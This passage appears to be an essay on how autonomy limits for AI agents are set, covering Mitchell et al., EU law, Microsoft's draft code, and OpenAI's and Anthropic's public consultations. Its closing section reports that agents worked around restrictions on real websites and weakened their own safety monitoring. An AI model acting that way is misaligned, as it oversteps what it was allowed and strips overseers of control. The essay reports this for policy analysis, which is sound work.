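Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, argue for a limit without relying on what the public wants. They examined how giving an agent more control would affect 14 values, such as accuracy, privacy and safety, and concluded that the risks to people increase with autonomy. For example, an agent with access to a bank account can easily buy things for its owner, but it could also empty the account. They saw no clear benefit from full autonomy and preferred agents that leave people some control. As a warning, they cite a false alarm in 1980, when computers reported more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America and people discovered the error by checking other warning systems.

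Mitchell and colleagues define a fully autonomous agent as one that can write and run its own code beyond constraints set in advance. This differs from level 5 on the scale by Feng and colleagues, where the user only observes. Mitchell and colleagues' ban wouldn't cover a level 5 bill-paying agent that could only read invoices, check payees and send payments. An agent that could write any program it needed to get past a bank's restrictions would be banned, even if every user wanted such an agent.

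The argument for limiting agents even when the public would accept the risk is strongest when the harm reaches other people. Criminals who hijack an agent could use the information it holds to find further victims, and the owner can't consent on the victims' behalf. The argument is weaker when only the owner's money is at risk, because the benefit depends on what the owner values. A blind user who struggles with payment websites may gain much more from an independent agent than a user who finds them easy.

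More human involvement doesn't always reduce the risk, since recruiters often follow an AI's bad recommendations. Mitchell and colleagues therefore make a better case for keeping certain abilities out of agents than for requiring a person to approve every action.

### Tightening a limit and loosening it

If risk sets a ceiling, the public might have authority to tighten a limit but not to loosen it. Setting autonomy at the lowest of the safe, legal and accepted levels has this effect. Defenders of this rule can say that loosening a limit exposes people to danger, while tightening it causes only some inconvenience. People are also entitled to refuse a service without giving a reason, but not to give up someone else's protection.

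This asymmetry mostly disappears when users set limits for themselves. A user may insist on approving every payment or let the agent pay anything up to $2,000, because adults can take risks with their own money. But users aren't free to loosen limits when the losses would fall on others, such as a spouse who shares the account.

The asymmetry is also doubtful when a majority tightens a limit for everyone. If 70 per cent of the public voted for a law requiring agents to get approval for every payment, most of them would spend a few extra minutes a month, but someone whose depression stops them opening bills for weeks at a time could have their electricity cut off. A majority might also tighten a limit out of prejudice, for example by banning agents from filling in official forms for people who don't speak the local language.

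In hiring, a stricter limit can cause the same kind of harm it is meant to prevent. Requiring a recruiter to decide could, as in the earlier example, deny interviews to six more of every 1,000 qualified applicants than letting the agent work alone. Relaxing the rule later wouldn't give those people their interviews back, which weakens the argument for preferring strict limits because a legislature can relax them next year, whereas nobody can undo the harm from a reckless agent.

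A narrower asymmetry is easier to defend, namely that people who would bear a risk have a stronger claim to refuse it than others have to impose it. Job applicants can therefore ask for a stricter limit on an agent that screens them, but recruiters and the general public can't loosen the limit on their behalf.

Applicants would also bear the harm from the stricter limit. In the example, each qualified applicant's chance of a wrongful rejection rises by 0.6 percentage points, and none of them knows beforehand who the six additional people wrongly rejected will be. They could reasonably accept that risk to have a human decide. The case changes if the recruiter's extra mistakes fall mainly on one group, because most applicants would then gain their protection by putting that group at greater risk.

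Loosening and tightening a limit therefore require different evidence. Anyone who wants to loosen a limit should show that the agent is safe and that the people at risk accept it, while anyone who wants to tighten a limit for others should show who would lose by it and why they should bear that loss.

### What each view implies for the two agents

| View | Paying the user's bills | Screening job applicants |
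|---|---|---|
| People subject to a power deserve a say | Each user decides, within rules that protect others | Applicants and citizens need a say through law |
| Preferences are evidence | Surveys help to choose the default | Surveys count once prejudiced answers are out |
| Norms should suit the role | The agent asks when a good bookkeeper would | The agent has duties to applicants as well as the employer |
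| Risk sets a ceiling | No code beyond set constraints, whatever users want | The same ceiling, whatever employers want |

All four views are compatible with letting users choose their own limits for bill payments, below a ceiling that protects other people. In hiring, the employer's preference is not final under any of the four.

Savulescu and colleagues offer a further reason to treat the two cases differently. In earlier research on self-driving cars, 76 per cent of participants preferred cars that would save the most lives, but they were more willing to buy a car that would protect them and their families. Savulescu and colleagues conclude that owners shouldn't program their own cars. An employer choosing a screening agent's limit is in a similar position to the car buyer because other people bear much of the risk, whereas someone choosing a limit for their own bills usually bears most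 of the risk themselves.

The views give different answers when most applicants want a human to make hiring decisions, even though an agent makes fewer mistakes than recruiters do and treats no group worse. If applicants have a claim to a say, a legislature may side with them even if it thinks they are mistaken. If preferences are evidence, the agent's record is enough to meet an objection about performance. But if applicants want someone who can explain the decision, ethical theories may disagree, and the applicants' wish should count for more. If norms should suit the role, the choice depends on whether a fair recruiter must be a person who can answer for the rejection. Mitchell and colleagues' argument is compatible with either a human or the agent deciding, provided that people keep some control over the agent.

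## Where the limits on today's agents come from

Legislators and companies set the limits on today's agents. No published case appears to show either of them deriving a limit from a survey of how much autonomy people accept. OpenAI's rule that its Dots agents need the user's approval for every purchase matches what most people in the Global Dialogues survey wanted. But a company worried about fraud and refunds might choose the same rule without asking anyone, so a match is weak evidence of where a limit came from. A company document that reports people's answers and names the limit the company changed because of them would be much better evidence.

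### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers "high-risk" AI systems, which include software that filters job applications. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limitations, stay alert to the tendency to rely on it too much, override or reverse its output, and stop it. The oversight must be proportionate to the risks and to the system's level of autonomy. Under another article, the employer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

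Article 14 does not require a recruiter to approve each rejection. It requires confirmation beforehand only for systems that identify people from biometric data such as their faces. Two people must normally verify a match from these systems before anyone acts on it. A screening agent that sends its own rejections could probably comply if a recruiter monitors it and can reverse its decisions.

These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them in an amending law published on 24 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. For the uses listed in Annex III of the act, which include recruitment, the new date is 2 December 2027, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS in *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*. *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, by the law firm Paul, Weiss, reports that the European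 Commission has issued draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk. The guidelines could matter for an agent that only schedules interviews.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, comes closer to an autonomy limit. It gives people the right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. Its preamble gives the example of online recruitment without human intervention. An employer therefore can't normally let an agent reject applicants at level 5, where the recruiter only reads the log.

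The exceptions are fairly wide, though. An organisation may automate such a decision if a law authorises it, the person explicitly consents, or the decision is necessary for a contract. In 2018 guidelines, the EU's data protection authorities accepted that an employer with tens of thousands of applications may need to sift them automatically. An employer that relies on consent or a contract must still let applicants ask for a human to intervene, give their point of view and contest the decision.

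Article 22 of the GDPR may still apply to an employer when a recruiter signs off on an automated decision. The guidelines require meaningful review by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if lenders draw strongly on it. The same reasoning could apply to an agent's ranking of job applicants if recruiters nearly always follow it.

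Neither article does much to limit an agent that pays its user's bills. Annex III doesn't list household payments. Article 22 protects people from decisions that organisations make about them, but a user who tells an agent to pay the electricity bill has made the decision themselves. A $60 payment would also rarely affect the user significantly enough for Article 22 to apply.

Preference data played no visible part in setting these limits. The Commission held an open consultation in 2020, before it proposed the AI Act, but people and organisations chose whether to respond, so the answers couldn't show what share of Europeans would accept a given level of autonomy.

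### Microsoft's draft code

On 14 September 2026, Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its own models. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, called it a constitution of sorts for future models (Reuters, *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control*, 2026). The draft ranks human control above finishing a task and requires a model to fail rather than work around the rules (THE Journal, *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, 2026). If a bank blocked outside agents from moving money, a bill-paying agent under this code would have to leave the bill unpaid, even an hour before the deadline.

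According to Gibson (2026), in *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code*, models must also stay within the bounds that operators set. They may not expand their goals on their own, and any agent they delegate work to must follow limits at least as strict. The operator of a screening agent is the employer or its software vendor. If the employer required a recruiter's signature before each rejection, the code would forbid the agent to skip it, but these rules don't oblige the employer to require one.

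Microsoft gave the public six weeks to comment on the draft and plans to revise it before starting to use it to guide its models in 2027. The comments may well improve the text, but they come from volunteers, as did the answers to the Commission's consultation, and Microsoft had already written the ranking when it asked for them.

Hennis (2026) points out in *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second* that the code binds the models Microsoft makes but not the others the company hosts. An employer could therefore use Microsoft's cloud to rent a screening agent that the code doesn't cover.

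### When OpenAI's and Anthropic's models should ask

OpenAI publishes the rules for its models in the Model Spec, which since September 2025 has required agents to act within an agreed scope of autonomy. The scope covers which intermediate goals the agent may pursue, which side effects are acceptable and how long it may run. It also covers what the agent should do when it reaches a decision that nobody has settled, such as ask for clarification or hand back control.

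Anthropic's equivalent is the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026. Under it, Claude should avoid losing time waiting for a human on long tasks where it reasonably can, for example by asking a question and continuing with other work in the meantime, or by making its choices easy to reverse. But Claude should take special care before destructive actions, because that is when pausing for confirmation is most likely to be worth the delay.

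Both companies leave a lot to the model's judgement. Neither rule sets a payment cap or specifies who must sign a rejection, so the product's developer, the employer or the user has to supply these details.

OpenAI also ranks the sources of an agent's instructions. According to the commentary *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the February 2025 Model Spec put OpenAI's own rules first, then the developer's instructions, then the user's, and last any untrusted text, such as a document that the agent reads while working. This order protects someone who uses an agent to pay bills, because a forged invoice that says "pay immediately" has no authority over the agent. But the same rule applies to a job applicant's cover letter. If the applicant uses it to ask for a human reader, the employer's agent may pass the request on, but it has no duty to comply unless the employer has told it to honour such requests.

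OpenAI developed the first Model Spec internally. In *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024), it said the draft reflected documents it already used, its research and its experience in designing how models behave. It has since asked members of the public for their views.

### What OpenAI asked the public

For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries. Each person read 5 to 20 prompts to an AI model, ranked four possible responses to each and explained the ranking. OpenAI chose prompts on which people might reasonably disagree. A separate AI model, the Model Spec Ranker, then ranked the same responses by how well they followed OpenAI's Model Spec. On average, people agreed with the ranker about 80 per cent of the time.

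Each set of four responses contains six pairs. If OpenAI measured agreement pair by pair, random guessing would have scored 50 per cent, and a typical participant disagreed with the Ranker about one pair per set. OpenAI also acknowledges that the Ranker had already been trained on human preference data. That training probably influenced how the Ranker interpreted the Spec, so it may account for some of the agreement.

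The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI turned them into proposed changes in two ways. In one, a reasoning model looked for patterns in the disagreements, drafted new wording and tested whether it made the Ranker agree more with the participants. In the other, a researcher read the answers and drafted changes, and a model checked them against the participants' written reasons. The researcher noticed some things the automated method missed, for example that participants would want a model to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent.

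OpenAI's internal reviewers then decided which proposals to adopt. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025) gives the outcome for three of them.

| Proposal | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Make clear that political content for a broad audience is allowed, whichever politician, party or campaign it concerns | Adopted |
| Allow more political content tailored to particular people or groups | Declined, because of the risk of political targeting on a large scale |
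| Allow erotica for consenting adults | Postponed until OpenAI has done more work on safeguards |

The adopted change clarified an existing rule. The other two proposals, which many participants supported, would have let the models do something new. OpenAI had a reasonable argument for caution, since a person who ranks one persuasive message can't see what would happen if a campaign sent a million of them. It could have explained this risk to the participants and asked them again. It didn't take its final proposals back to them, and it lists this as one of the limitations of the exercise.

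OpenAI also says it is less likely to adopt changes to rules that rank higher in the order of authority. Public input therefore has the least influence over the rules that users can't override, where it arguably matters most.

None of the three proposals covers when an agent should stop and ask. Participants ranked written responses rather than actions, but the format would work for actions too. OpenAI could show people a $300 repair bill and have them rank four things an agent might do: pay it, pay it and notify the user, ask first, or leave it to the user. For an agent that screens job applicants, OpenAI would need to recruit job seekers and ask them to answer as applicants.

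### Anthropic's collective constitution

Anthropic had tried a more open format in 2023, with the Collective Intelligence Project. About 1,000 Americans voted on short statements about how an AI should behave, and could add their own. Anthropic combined the statements with broad support into a constitution and left out those that divided people or that most people rejected. About half of the ideas in this constitution overlapped with the one Anthropic's staff had written.

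The researchers then trained one model on each constitution. According to *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), the model trained on the public's version showed less bias on nine social dimensions, such as age and disability, and did equally well in tests of language, mathematics and helpfulness. Following the public's principles caused no obvious loss of quality, at least for a chatbot of that period.

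But the public's model was an experiment, and Anthropic didn't adopt its constitution as a whole. The only documented effect on a product is a principle encouraging respect for disability rights, which Anthropic reported adding from the exercise when it released Claude 3 in March 2024. Most consultations can't be linked so clearly to a real change. The principle doesn't address autonomy, though, because the participants were writing rules for a chatbot that couldn't pay a bill or reject an applicant.

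### No reported change from the forum on agents

The Industry-Wide Forum asked people about agents, so if public input has changed an autonomy limit anywhere, it is likely to have happened here. However, Meta's account of the forum, updated in March 2026, lists participants' preferences and mentions no product that Meta changed as a result. Meta says only that such consultation helps companies understand what people expect, and that it hopes the forum can be a blueprint for further discussion.

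Microsoft also took part in the forum, and its draft code appeared ten months later. Both the code and the participants favour human control, but so did many people and companies before the forum. The timing therefore isn't good evidence that the forum influenced the code.

Companies may have used the results without announcing it. A product manager who read that people were wary of agents in finance might have dropped a plan for unattended payments, and nobody outside the company would know. But if companies don't disclose these changes, participants can't tell whether their weekend made a difference, and critics can't check whether the company followed only the answers it liked. OpenAI did better here by recording what it adopted and declined, although it alone made the decisions.

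Records of users' behaviour have come closer to changing a limit. When Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code, it cited how rarely people had caught dangerous commands. Those data measure how well people review an agent's actions, not how much autonomy they want it to have.

### Choosing a limit and enforcing it

A well-chosen limit works only if the agent follows it. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, in most cases by working around a restriction instead of stopping. The same month, OpenAI described two cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

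Written rules such as the Model Spec work only to the extent that the model follows them. Researchers have begun to measure how well models do this, for example in *SpecEval* (2025), but measuring failures doesn't prevent them. Some limits can be enforced outside the model. A bank can refuse any payment above the user's $100 cap, and an employer's email system can hold back a rejection until a recruiter has logged in and signed it. These controls work even if the agent misunderstands the limit, provided it can't change the settings.
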